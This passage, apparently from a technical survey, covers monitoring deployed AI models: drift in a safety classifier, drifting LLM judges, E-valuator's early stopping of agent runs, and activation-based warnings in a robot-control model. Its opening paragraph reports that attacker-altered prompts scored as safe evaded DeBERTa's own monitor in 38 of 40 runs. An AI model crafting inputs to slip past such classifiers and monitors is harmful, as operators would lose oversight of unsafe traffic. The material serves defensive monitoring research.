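Leong states that the study measures changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were not, so an alarm could mean that the classifier was correctly catching more harmful prompts. A worse problem is that a monitor can raise no alarm when the classifier is wrong. In a test with 22 prompts that attackers' methods had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe, DeBERTa's own monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs because the scores looked like those of ordinary traffic.

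### Language models as judges

An operator can label open-ended answers by having another language model judge them. Any of the error-tracking methods can then run on these labels, but the results will reflect the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

A judge that flags 80% of bad answers and 5% of good ones will flag 12.5% of all answers when 10% are bad. If the judge's provider updates it and it starts flagging 12% of good answers, the flagged share rises to 18.8%. That is enough to trigger a monitor with a tolerance of five points, although the answers are as good as before. A judge that becomes more lenient can hide a real decline in quality. If it flags only 45% of bad answers and still flags 5% of good ones, the flagged share is 13% even after the share of bad answers has doubled to 20%.

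An operator can check whether the judge has changed by having it rescore a fixed set of human-graded answers every week. The answers stay the same, so a clear change in the scores must come from the judge or the software that serves it. Running a judge with open weights on the operator's own machines avoids unannounced updates.

Neither step helps if the judge stays the same but users bring tasks that it grades badly. People then have to grade a random sample of recent answers, and prediction-powered monitoring can use their grades to correct for the judge's mistakes.

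### Stopping an agent's run early

A language-model agent works through a task in many steps, such as searches and calculations, and a judge can score the run after each one. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn these scores into a sequential test of whether the run will fail. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded. With S₁ to S_t as the scores so far, the test statistic is

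M_t = p₀(S₁,…,S_t) / p₁(S₁,…,S_t)

where p₀ is the density of such scores in failed runs and p₁ their density in successful ones. To estimate it, the program trains a classifier on past runs to predict the probability of success, g_t, from the scores so far. If π is the overall share of successful runs, then

M_t ≈ ((1 − g_t)/g_t) × (π/(1 − π))

For example, if 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current one a 20% chance, M_t is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

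If the densities were known exactly, M_t would be a test martingale and Ville's inequality would set the threshold. Because the densities are estimates, the program instead records the highest M_t in each of a separate set of successful runs and chooses a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. For a 10% false-alarm rate, the version that Sadhuka and colleagues tested needs at least 49 successful runs for this step.

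With a 40% false-alarm rate allowed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Stopping a run whenever the judge's raw score fell below 0.4 stopped 84% of failing runs and 60% of successful ones. On mathematics problems, E-valuator saved 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%, which is worthwhile only if computation is expensive.

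The guaranteed false-alarm rate holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs, so a change in the tasks, the agent or the judge can invalidate it. The judge for two of the agents was Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the models affected by Anthropic's compiler fault in 2025. An operator who had set the threshold before the fault could not have relied on that rate during it.

### Warning signs inside a robot-control model

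A monitor with access to a model's weights can look for signs of failure in the model's internal activity. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. In simulation, the model completed 57 of 100 tasks with normal images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

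Mahato and Ren trained a logistic regression on one layer's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs with the rectangle, it ranked those steps above earlier ones with an AUC of 0.97. A disagreement measure, based on how much the robot's chosen action varied when each image was slightly altered, had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The regression's AUC dropped to 0.69 when the camera image shifted position instead.

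These figures don't show that the monitor can predict new failures, because the training and test runs had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. With the alarm threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on normal images, the monitor gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run on those images. Some may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 normal runs in the main experiment failed. But an operator who stopped the robot at each warning would interrupt it several times per task.

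Mahato and Ren also changed the colours of the images and recorded no failures in 100 runs, which is hard to reconcile with 43 failures on unaltered images. They could not calculate an AUC for that shift because there were no failures to predict.
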